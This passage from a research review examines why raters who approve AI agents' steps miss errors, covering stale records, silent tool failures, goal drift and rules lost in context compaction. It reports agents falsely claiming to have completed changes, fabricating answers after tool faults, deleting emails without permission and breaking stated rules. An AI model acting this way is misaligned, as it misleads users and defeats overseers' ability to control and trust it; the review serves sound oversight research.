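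The model used one of three strategies: following the link with the best score, keeping several of the best-scoring paths open, or simulating where each link would lead before choosing. The first two often led it into traps, while simulating ahead avoided many of them. All three strategies did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all three failed when they forced a first move into a trap. This is strong evidence that the first move caused the difference between the strategies, at least in this setting.

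A rater who scored each link by its apparent relevance would have approved the traps. But the network was fully available, so these mistakes were foreseeable to anyone who looked ahead. How far ahead matters too. Wang and colleagues prove that for a task of H steps, there are cases in which a planner who looks only k steps ahead falls short of the best result by at least

R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

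where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 21-step task, looking 4 steps ahead can miss four such rewards, and looking 9 ahead can still miss two.

Newer benchmarks add limited budgets. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) has 304 tasks with stated budgets and a price for each action, and tests whether agents choose different tools when the budget changes. *BAGEN* (2026) asks models partway through a run to estimate the budget they still need or to answer "impossible", so that someone can stop a hopeless run early. Its tasks include Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. A reliable warning would have been useful before the organiser paid for the recording. But researchers would have to restart a run with a different early purchase to show that the original one ruined it, as Wang and colleagues did with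 first moves.

### Approving the plan first

There is only weak evidence that people catch problems with an agent's early choices when they are asked to approve its whole plan before it acts. The plan can make such problems visible. For example, it can show that two purchases won't fit the same budget, which neither purchase shows alone.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. Some participants could edit the plan before the assistant started, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the result was correct.

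| Task | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, although the tutorial had explained that the assistant could carry out only one action per step. People could succeed only by editing the plan, and few managed it. Among those who couldn't edit it, only 11 to 20% distrusted the plan, even though it never worked. In the alarm task, people often made a good plan worse. In the trip task, the plan was fine but the assistant tended to pick an unsuitable itinerary, so checking the actions helped and editing the plan didn't.

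People in the experiment could edit the plans. If they could only have accepted or rejected them, they couldn't have spoiled the alarm plan, but they would probably have accepted the currency plan as well. The assistant was also much weaker than current agents. All the flaws were present from the start, so nobody had to anticipate a new requirement.

Even a plan that the agent follows may not improve the outcome. In the experiments in *The Default Trap* (2026), agents received written priorities for what to look up first. In simulated retail and airline tasks, the priorities strongly affected the agents' first choice, but success changed by only −6.7 to +5.1 points compared with no plan. Across all settings, the change ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 points. Orlanski and colleagues likewise found that telling agents to plan before coding lowered the strict score for all three models they tried,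 though nobody reviewed those plans.

Plans may help more when they record a carefully considered design decision. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research in which models given an architecture document wrote code that followed the intended design more closely, but notes that the document has to be right. For the code-search program, the document might say that support for more languages is likely to be needed. In a useful experiment, reviewers would approve designs for the first checkpoint, with only half the reviewers knowing the later requirements, and agents would then build each approved design through the fifth checkpoint. If the designs approved without that knowledge did nearly as well as the others, most of the later problems were foreseeable, but if they did much worse, better review of the first plan would have prevented few of those problems.

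## Experiments on records that stop agreeing across steps

A rater who approves an agent's steps depends on three versions of the same facts. The *actual state* is what the files, accounts and databases contain. The agent's *belief* is what its working history implies they contain. The *displayed state* is what the rater sees, such as a permission prompt. Suppose the agent read last week that a workshop was booked for 12 May. The venue has since moved it to 13 May, but the agent proposes a reminder for 12 May. The rater has no reason to object, because the prompt reflects the agent's belief, not the venue's records.

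*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent's beliefs go out of date so easily. When an agent reads a value, the result stays unchanged in its working history, and the agent treats it as current until it reads the value again or is told it has changed.

### How the versions come apart

Agents often update one record but not another that should match it. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated customer whose $745 mixer was 15 days late and stuck with the carrier. The agent opened a support ticket, explained the refund rules and marked the ticket solved. The ticket should have stayed on hold because the carrier's record still showed a problem. A rater with the full history could have caught the error, since the agent had looked up the tracking record.

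A tool call can also fail without returning an error. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four nearly identical requests to a commercial search service, and the service returned a success code for each.

| Seniority | Number of employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | No filter | 160,884 |

The service expects a comma in the range. When the range had a hyphen instead, the service returned as many results as it did with no size filter. A rater would see a sensible request followed by a success code.

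*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice such failures by making one tool call go wrong in runs by six models. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time, but only 58.8% of the time when the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. When the call had worked, they still reported a problem 26.8% of the time.

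The wrong values changed what the agents believed but not the underlying records, and they had little effect on the final state. About 60% of these runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, compared with 63% agreement between two fault-free runs. But an agent that reads a wrong balance and repeats it to a customer has misinformed the customer, even if the database is unchanged. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6 to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently giving an answer it had never obtained.

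After a timeout, it may be unclear whether an agent's action happened. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the call failed before doing anything, it is still running, or it finished but its effect isn't visible yet. A lookup can find nothing in all three cases, but retrying is safe only in the first. In the other two, the agent may pay for the venue twice. A rater who knows about the timeout can ask for better evidence but can't tell from the history which case it is. The harness may also repeat a call automatically, and *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) notes that these retries aren't visible to the model. Someone who approves only the model's proposals can't see them either.

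Two agents can produce an inconsistent result even when each does its job properly. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a computer cluster where several services were using a faulty version of their software. One agent had to find and repair the affected services, and the other had to set up a trial copy of one service, called a canary, with whatever version that service was using. The second agent read the version before the repair, so it built the canary from the faulty version. The repair agent had listed the services before the canary existed, so it never fixed the canary. Both agents reported success, and the faulty canary stayed in place, ready to receive live traffic at the next release.

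The canary would have been fine if either agent had finished before the other started. A rater who saw only one agent's full history would have had little reason to object to any of its steps. Lyu and colleagues think no stronger model would have acted differently. That may be too generous, because the repair agent's closing check listed the canary and the agent decided it was outside the task. On ten pairs of tasks that the researchers designed to conflict, uncoordinated agents got an acceptable result in only 13% of trials.

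### Comparing the final database with the required one

τ-bench, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, an agent passes if the final database is identical to the required one and its replies contain the information the customer needed.

Newer tests in the same family are harder. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. According to figures in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), the best result among models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 was about 26%. Even when the models received the necessary documents at the start, the best result was 40%, so finding the rules was not their only difficulty.

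Li and colleagues tested more recent models on 507 tasks from five kinds of business, including car insurance and hotel bookings. Each model attempted each task 20 times. An attempt could take any route to the right final state, but it failed if any changes were missing, wrong or extra.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
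| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all 20 attempts on only 0.03% of them. It evidently completes about half the tasks reliably and has trouble with the rest. GPT-5.4 completed 91% of the tasks at least once, so on about 60% of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

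Valid tool calls can leave a wrong final state because a tool usually checks only whether it can carry out the call, not whether the task or the company's rules allow it. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a customer asked for more time to pay a $210 insurance bill. The agent confirmed her identity, saw that she had already had two payment arrangements that year, and granted a third. Every call worked, but her type of account allowed only two arrangements. A prompt to approve a new due date would have looked routine, but a rater with the policy and the payment history could have refused.

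In another case, an employee needed write access to a program. The tool returned an error because the employee already had read-only access, but the agent replied that it had updated the access. Li and colleagues attributed an average of 80% of failures to the agent not recovering from an error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition. In another 10%, the changes went through but were wrong. For Claude Opus 5, the shares were 96% and 2%. Most of its failures therefore left some trace in a tool result, so raters who see those results have a chance of catching them. A reviewer that receives only the agent's actions, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, would miss the trace.

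### Steps that change things and steps that only read

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, asked whether some steps matter more than others. They divided the steps on τ-bench into those that change something, such as cancelling a booking, and those that only read. Only 14 to 18% were changing steps. For each run, the researchers compared the number of changing steps with the number in a successful run of the same task:

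departure = | changing steps in this run − changing steps in the successful run |

They calculated the departure in reading steps the same way. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each additional departure reduced the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Model | Airline, changing | Airline, reading | Retail, changing | Retail, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
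| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |

The paper's abstract reverses the two largest figures, giving 92% for airline tasks and 96% for retail. A 96% cut in the odds of success would reduce an 80% chance to about 14%, while a 19% cut would reduce it only to 76%.

A serious weakness of the measure, though, is that it counts the steps that change the database but ignores what they change, so a run that cancels the wrong booking can have a departure of zero. τ-bench also grades runs by comparing databases. An extra or missing change will therefore usually fail the run, while an extra lookup can't alter the database, so the regression partly reflects how the benchmark scores runs. The measure also weights missing and extra changes equally, although a rater could stop only an extra one. The result still supports having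 raters spend most of their attention on the one step in six that changes something.

Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard called SABER, in which a second model checks whether the agent's next action would change anything. If so, it describes the action and its effects in plain language and asks the user to confirm. The system also reminds the agent of the relevant rules before such actions, and keeps only the most relevant parts of the earlier conversation in the agent's context.

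Before their main tests, Cuadron and colleagues corrected τ-bench because some of its required databases were wrong. In one task, the agent could pass only by issuing a $150 certificate that the airline's policy didn't allow. They estimate that such flaws had limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, also repaired 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks. The table shows success rates on Cuadron and colleagues' corrected version.

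| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Retail, without SABER | Retail, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The weakest model gained most, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on retail tasks. The reminders and the confirmations both contributed to the gains. In a separate comparison on the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58% to about 68% with either one alone, and to 79% with both. On retail tasks, it did better with either one alone than with both.

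An AI model played the user and gave the confirmations, so real users might do better or worse. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. The confirmation message also describes only what the agent proposes, so it can reveal that the agent is about to cancel the wrong booking, but not that the booking has changed since the agent last read it.

### Bringing the actual state back into view

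A harness can re-read the state before a change, check it afterwards, or group several changes so that either all take effect or none do. The table shows what a step rater would learn from seeing the result of each.

| Inconsistency | Re-reading before a change | Checking after a change | Grouping changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record updated, another forgotten | Only if it covers both records | Yes, if a rule links them | Yes, if a check before release links them |
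| Silent tool failure | Only if it covers the affected record | Yes, if the check can recognise a wrong result | Only with such a check |
| Stale reading | Yes, unless the state changes again before the write | Only after the change | Yes, if the system rejects groups based on old readings |
| Repeated action | Yes, once the first attempt is visible | Yes, but after the duplicate | Not by itself |
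| Two agents at once | Only changes made before the re-read | Yes, if a rule covers both agents' records | Yes, if the system tracks what both agents read |

Re-reading a record before writing to it leaves a gap in which the record can change. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) placed another user's change in that gap. Re-reading followed by a separate write then produced an unsafe change in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing without any check. Re-reading would catch many changes if the timing were less unlucky, but waiting for human approval can make the gap much longer. If the organiser takes ten minutes to answer a prompt, the booking could change in that time, so the harness should check again after the approval.

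A *conditional write* closes the gap by having the database check a condition and make the change as a single operation. Zheng and colleagues tried two kinds of condition. The first required that nobody had changed the record. It prevented unsafe writes but also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after some other change. The second required only that the relevant facts still held. It blocked none of those safe actions and prevented every unsafe write that its conditions covered, but it missed all five extra hazards outside them. For the workshop, a condition on the date wouldn't help if the venue had changed its closing time.

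Telling agents about changes can also help. Lyu and colleagues built a system that notifies an agent when something it has read changes and lets the agent decide whether to revise its work. On the ten conflicting pairs, the system came within 5% of the accuracy of running the agents one after the other and was 1.4 times as fast. But current information doesn't always prevent conflicts. In an *S-Bus* (2026) test, four agents edited a single shared record and damaged it more often when all had current information (40.6%) than when one had an outdated view (29.1%). The agents with current information tended to propose the same fix.

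Checks after a change work better when the harness runs them than when the agent is told to. Kraishan told two models to check every tool result, but they didn't notice any more of the wrong values. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) has the harness compare each result with *invariants*, conditions that should always hold. If a result fails twice, the harness withholds it, or adds a warning instead if the check itself may be wrong. A rater could see the same warning. In Ye and Dang's search, an invariant could flag a filter that leaves the number of results unchanged.

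*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes retrying a timed-out action only after a check confirms that it hasn't succeeded. Its method also attaches an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and act on it only once. Keys can prevent duplicates that a lookup would miss, but many tools don't accept them. In the tests reported in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, only two of the eleven tools that needed keys accepted them. A lookup that missed delayed effects was worse than no lookup, because agents trusted it and didn't ask for help.

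A *transaction* is a group of changes that take effect together. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, adapted the idea to agents that book trips and send emails. Their system makes reversible changes immediately and undoes them if the group fails, but holds emails until the group is ready. When the researchers made tool calls fail 30% of the time, agents using the system completed 57% of 30 retail tasks without leaving stray changes, compared with 0 to 7% for most alternatives. Restarting from a saved checkpoint did almost as well, at 53%.

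Atomix had a clearer advantage with emails. Out of 500 that should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, the checkpoint method sent 200, and a system that only reverses changes afterwards sent 400. But Atomix depends on correct labels, and it sent 300 when the researchers mislabelled the emails as reversible.

Transactions could also help raters by letting them approve related changes together. *Cordon* (2026) treats a whole task as one transaction and holds its external effects until a check has examined them together. An organiser could then review the new workshop date along with the messages to guests, and notice if the messages were missing. Atomix doesn't check whether a group of changes makes sense, though developers can add such a check before the changes are released. It also can't guarantee that either all the changes happen or none do when a group contains two irreversible actions,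 because the first may succeed before the second fails. For example, an agent might pay for a non-refundable hall and then fail to pay the caterer.

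## Experiments on goals and constraints dropped midway

An agent's working history also contains its instructions, which can stop affecting its actions long before the task is over. Suppose the workshop organiser asks for step-free access and the agent books a venue with stairs. The agent may have started pursuing something else, such as the lowest price. It may still have been trying to arrange an accessible workshop but never checked the entrance. Or a summary may have replaced the organiser's message and left out the request. The booking is the same in each case, but a rater would need different information to prevent it.

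### A fund manager under pressure

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent manages a portfolio over many quarters, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock suits only one of these goals. News reports and emails push the agent towards the other goal, for example by complaining about poor returns, but they never tell it to change goals.

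All four models drifted to some degree. When the instructions only named profit as the goal, agents under pressure invested 51 to 93 percentage points less of their budget in profitable stocks than agents without pressure. Drift fell substantially when the instructions added that profit was the only goal and that the agent should ignore emissions.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift as

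0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

For an agent that has invested all its money, drift is the share of that money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed essentially no drift. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted.

The newer models did worse when they inherited a portfolio and its history from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, although the original instructions were still in their context. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. This resembles the self-conditioning in the running-total task.

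The effect depends on the task. Menon and colleagues also had agents rank patients in a simulated emergency department, where the instructions were to put insured patients first and the pressure was to put the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The researchers think sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. In this task, "drift" meant treating the sickest patients first, so the score measures whether agents followed the instructions, not whether the instructions were good.

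### Right purchases, missing sales

In another version of the investment test, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 quarters and then switch to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini managed the portfolio until ten quarters after the switch, when a newer model took over. Most of the newer models correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested each quarter's new money accordingly. But they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited, although their instructions were to use the entire budget, including existing holdings. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated its drift within ten quarters.

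Suppose an agent inherits $40 million of the wrong stocks and correctly invests $1 million in each of the next ten quarters. At the end, 80% of the portfolio is still in the wrong stocks. A rater who approved the purchases one at a time made no mistake on any of them, because the agent's error was that it never proposed selling the old stocks. A rater who could see the whole portfolio could at least ask why those stocks were still there.

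Arike and colleagues anticipated the problem and scored drift through action separately from drift through inaction. The action score covers what the agent does with its available money, and the inaction score is based on how much of the final portfolio consists of stocks the agent should have sold. An evaluation of new purchases alone would give a good score to an agent that had left most of the job undone.

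Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. In the takeover test, GPT-5-mini often fell short of the goal when its instructions left out existing holdings, but followed it consistently when they were included. Adding this detail made much less difference to the other models, so unclear instructions can't explain all of the drift.

### Rules that fade while still in view

An agent can also keep its goal but break a rule that is still in its working history. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models investigate a simulated website fault. Early on, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Some turns later, Gamage asked for a detailed report.

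Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time when the request came at turn 5, but only 33% of the time at turn 16. It still included the required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this difference between prohibitions and requirements, while Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rules. The amount of text in the history, not the number of turns, predicted failures.

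Gamage uses "omission constraint" to mean a prohibition. Breaking one is an action, so a rater who knows the rule can see the violation and reject it. But a rater who took the incident number as a sign that the agent was still following its instructions would be badly misled. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond formatting. Bullet points are a natural choice in a long report, so an agent might be much more inclined to break a rule against them than a rule against deleting files.

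*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke rules in their instructions more often when something in their surroundings appealed to a competing value such as privacy or security. Working for more steps also increased violations, but less consistently.

### How compaction removes a requirement

Context compaction can take a requirement out of the agent's view altogether. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied it in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. The default procedure is typical:

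1. After each turn, the harness compares the length of the working history with a limit. Many harnesses set this at 90 to 95% of what the model can read at once.
2. When the history reaches the limit, the harness asks a model, usually the agent itself, for a summary. The request covers what the agent has done, which files it is changing, what comes next, and any user constraints that should persist.
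3. The harness starts a new history with its general instructions, the summary and a message telling the agent to continue.
4. At the next compaction, the model summarises the previous summary together with everything that has happened since.

If the first summary leaves out a rule, later summaries can't restore it unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file. *RECAP* (2026) describes a method that keeps the original task instructions and the latest action with its result alongside the summary. This would protect the organiser's request for step-free access, which was in the first message, but not a request made halfway through.

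Salle and colleagues suggest that models drop rules from their summaries because they write the summaries to help themselves continue the task. An agent can go on booking a workshop without knowing about the request for a ramp, but it needs that request to book the right workshop.

### Emails deleted without permission

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After about 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the history, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions.

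| Condition | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (about 37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five ways of saying "continue", so they weren't fully independent, but the difference is large.

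Restating the instruction helped less than one might expect, perhaps because the rest of the summary was also misleading. In an example from the paper, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent that reads this alongside "don't act until I tell you to" and then receives the message "continue" could take that message as permission to delete.

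Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents break a rule because it is missing from their compacted history. In each scenario, a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" appears early, and much later someone asks the agent to break it. Seven models never broke the rule when they had the full history, but they broke it 30% of the time after compaction. In a test where Chen edited the summaries by hand, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule in a long history without compaction, so length alone wasn't responsible.

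The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek-V4. The effect was much larger for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, than for rules against things the models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. This is a problem because an agent can learn company-specific rules only from its instructions.

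### Why estimates of the loss disagree

In real coding sessions, compaction loses some kinds of instruction far more often than others. Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 sessions with coding agents, and checked whether the next summary preserved each one.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | "Show a warning when the file is missing" | 6.2% |
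| Process instruction | "Pause for review between phases" | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | "Don't touch the login code" | 36.8% |
| All constraints | | 19% |

The examples are illustrative. Losing process instructions is a particular problem for step approval, because a request to pause for review is a request for a rater to judge the step.

Other studies found very different survival rates. Wang and colleagues found that 17% of the rules they inserted into long histories survived. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used Claude Code's compaction prompt on real configuration files for coding agents. They found that 53% of safety rules survived one round of compaction and 10% survived five.

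| Study | Material | Constraints that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rules inserted into long histories | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules already present in coding tasks | At most 28.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Agents' configuration files | 53% after one round, 10% after five |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating in a programming test | About 69% after one round |
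| Salle and colleagues | Real coding sessions | 81% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies defined a constraint. More than a third of the constraints in the real coding sessions were feature requirements, which summaries usually keep. Wang and colleagues counted only conditions on how to carry out the main task, not the task itself. They also placed most rules at the start of the history, and one set of histories consisted of about 128 separate conversations joined together. A model could reasonably treat a remark from the first conversation as no longer applicable. But the survival rate for constraints was also low in their long research tasks, which were single continuous runs, so joining conversations can't fully explain the losses.

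The compaction method also affects how many rules survive. The 17% average includes methods that keep only the last five turns or remove individual words, and these preserved none of the inserted rules. In the programming test, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Shorter summaries lose more rules. When Chen reduced the permitted length from 300 words to 15, survival fell from 88% to 23%. Fewer rules also survive when the history is longer. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, about 90% survived when the history was only 10,000 tokens long.

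The studies also defined survival differently. Salle and colleagues counted a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, while Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for its key words. Even with the same standard, a second AI judge raised the measured loss in the real coding sessions from 19% to 24.5%. The studies therefore don't establish a single survival rate, and anyone who relies on compaction should test their own harness with the kinds of rules they use.

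### Why task scores barely change

Despite these losses, compaction often has little effect on whether an agent completes its task. Salle and colleagues varied how long the history could get before the harness compacted it in three long tests, which involved reproducing research, rebuilding programs and training small AI models. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest limit and two at the highest, but its scores hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores also hardly changed, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest limit.

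The researchers attribute the result to the agents' ability to read files and recover most of what they had lost. The goal stayed the same throughout, and the code showed how far the work had got. The rules against cheating appeared only in the first message, so an agent couldn't recover them from its own code. A test that scores the finished program will mostly miss the loss of such a rule.

A dropped constraint does no harm unless it becomes relevant. In the real coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints that the researchers followed up never came up again. Agents violated 7 of the 24 that did (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%), a difference that could easily be chance. In the programming test, agents were about twice as likely to violate constraints after a summary dropped them, but violations were so rare that this could also be chance. Most of Claude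 Opus 4.6's violations in that test came before the first compaction.

These findings are compatible with the inbox experiment, because Chen and Wang and colleagues designed situations in which the lost rule was about to matter, whereas Salle and colleagues observed how often such situations arose during other work. In the real sessions, the summary had preserved 26 of the 33 constraints that agents violated after a compaction. This suggests that compaction is only part of the problem, so agents need watching even when they still have the rule.

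### A decision the agent forgot

Compaction can also remove the agent's own decisions. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) examined a session in which a simulated user wanted to copy text from a terminal program without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to intercept the program's copy function and decided to use it, but stated this decision only in its private reasoning. The harness compacted the history before the agent had written any of the code. Afterwards the agent built a workaround and told the user, wrongly, that the original approach was impossible.

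The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. With the harness's default summary, it did so in 13 of 35. Their own method, which keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text word for word, raised this to 24 of 35. When GPT-6.1 Terra took over the session, it followed the plan in none of 20 runs with default summaries. Those summaries all described the investigation as finished and unsuccessful.

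The results show that compaction changed the outcome, because everything before it was identical. They don't show how often this happens, because Woolford and Suzuki chose this session for its faulty compaction. Each later step could still look sensible. If a method really is impossible, a workaround is a good idea, so a rater could object only by remembering the earlier investigation. When the simulated user pushed back in the original session, the agent found the method again.

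### What the rater still knows

If a summary drops a requirement, a rater who reads the same summary as the agent will miss it too. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors in a summary can't be detected from the compacted history alone. Using a different model as the rater probably wouldn't help, since GLM-5.1 followed rules well until it had to work from another model's summary. In the inbox example, a rater with only the summary would see an agent deleting spam, as its task seemed to require.

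A rater that still has the original instruction can refuse the deletion, even without the full history. In the tool-use histories that Wang and colleagues used, only about 9 of every 120 turns came from the user, and the research histories had a single user message in about 100,000 tokens. A harness could therefore easily give a model rater every user message, even when the full history is far too long to include. This works best for prohibitions, because the rater can check each proposed action against them. If the agent omits a required step, the rater still needs a later action to block.

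In the inbox case, the lost instruction required the user's permission for deletions, so a harness that asks the user before every deletion still enforces it. This safeguard fails if the user has already approved deletions as a category or has handed approval to a model such as Anthropic's classifier, which can lose the instruction in the same way.

### Keeping requirements out of the summary

The most promising remedy is to store requirements separately and add them back after every compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraints into a list. This preserved over 90% of the constraints, and models then chose the option that followed the constraint 93 to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% when they had only the summary. The questions had two answer choices, so 54% is close to guessing, and choosing the right answer is easier than acting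 on it over a long task. Chen's version reinserted the rules word for word, which brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens.

For firm limits, Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes "ask" rules, for actions that should always prompt the user, and "deny" rules, for actions that should never run. Claude Code checks both before it runs the classifier, so compaction can't remove them. Users can put broader conventions in a project file called CLAUDE.md, which both the agent and the classifier read.

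Saving the whole history to a file seems less useful. An agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to search for it. Salle and colleagues tried saving the history and included the file's location in the summary, but scores didn't improve. They didn't report whether it helped agents follow the rules.

A separate list also depends on someone recognising which sentences are requirements. Zerhoudi and colleagues kept about 96% of safety rules over five rounds by sorting the text first and leaving the rules unchanged. But when they asked a model to sort sentences by type, it recognised every rule phrased as a command and only 62% of those phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". When they instead asked whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe, the model recognised 90% of the rules phrased as facts. Similarly, if an organiser writes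 that the speaker uses a wheelchair, a model could easily treat this as background about the speaker rather than a requirement for the venue. The model is more likely to keep the requirement if the organiser writes "Book only a venue with step-free access".

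## Step labels compared with where runs were lost

When researchers restarted agents from points inside failed runs, the largest drops in the chance of success were rarely at the steps that people or models had labelled. The labels are therefore not a reliable guide to which steps a live rater should have refused, even though someone labelling a finished run can read every step and see what each choice led to.

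### Good steps in failed runs

The 1,000 runs that Fan and colleagues collected for *AgentProcessBench* come from four sets of tasks. The table shows how often annotators gave a step the highest mark (+1) or the lowest (−1).

| Tasks | +1 in failed runs | −1 in failed runs | −1 in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.5% | 64.6% | 14.0% |
| GAIA (web research) | 27.1% | 62.6% | 12.4% |
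| BFCL (tool use over several turns) | 64.3% | 31.9% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 47.3% | 48.0% | 8.0% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that runs fail because local mistakes accumulate, not because of a single wrong action. The labels don't show whether this is right, because annotators also gave −1 to later steps that depended on a mistake. If an agent misreads a price and relies on it in the next six steps, seven steps are marked −1 for one mistake.

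A high share of correct steps can also be misleading. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and had fewer chances to make mistakes. In the question-answering sets, the first mistake was often in the first step, such as a badly formatted search. In customer service, it tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request.

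The best model judge got about four in five labels right but still gave +1 too often. Smaller models were least accurate on harder tasks. An earlier version of Qwen3-4B correctly identified the first mistake in 59% of runs on HotpotQA but only 29% on GAIA.

Step labels can still help in choosing between finished attempts. When DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, picked one of eight attempts at each GAIA task by predicting which would succeed, it was right 56.6% of the time. When it also used its own step labels, it was right 64.2% of the time. The scores are all multiples of 1/53, so the gain seems to be four tasks.

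Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the runs without the AI models' suggestions, to check whether the suggestions had influenced the original annotators. The new group matched 84% of the original labels, compared with 89% agreement between the original annotators, so the suggestions probably had only a modest effect.

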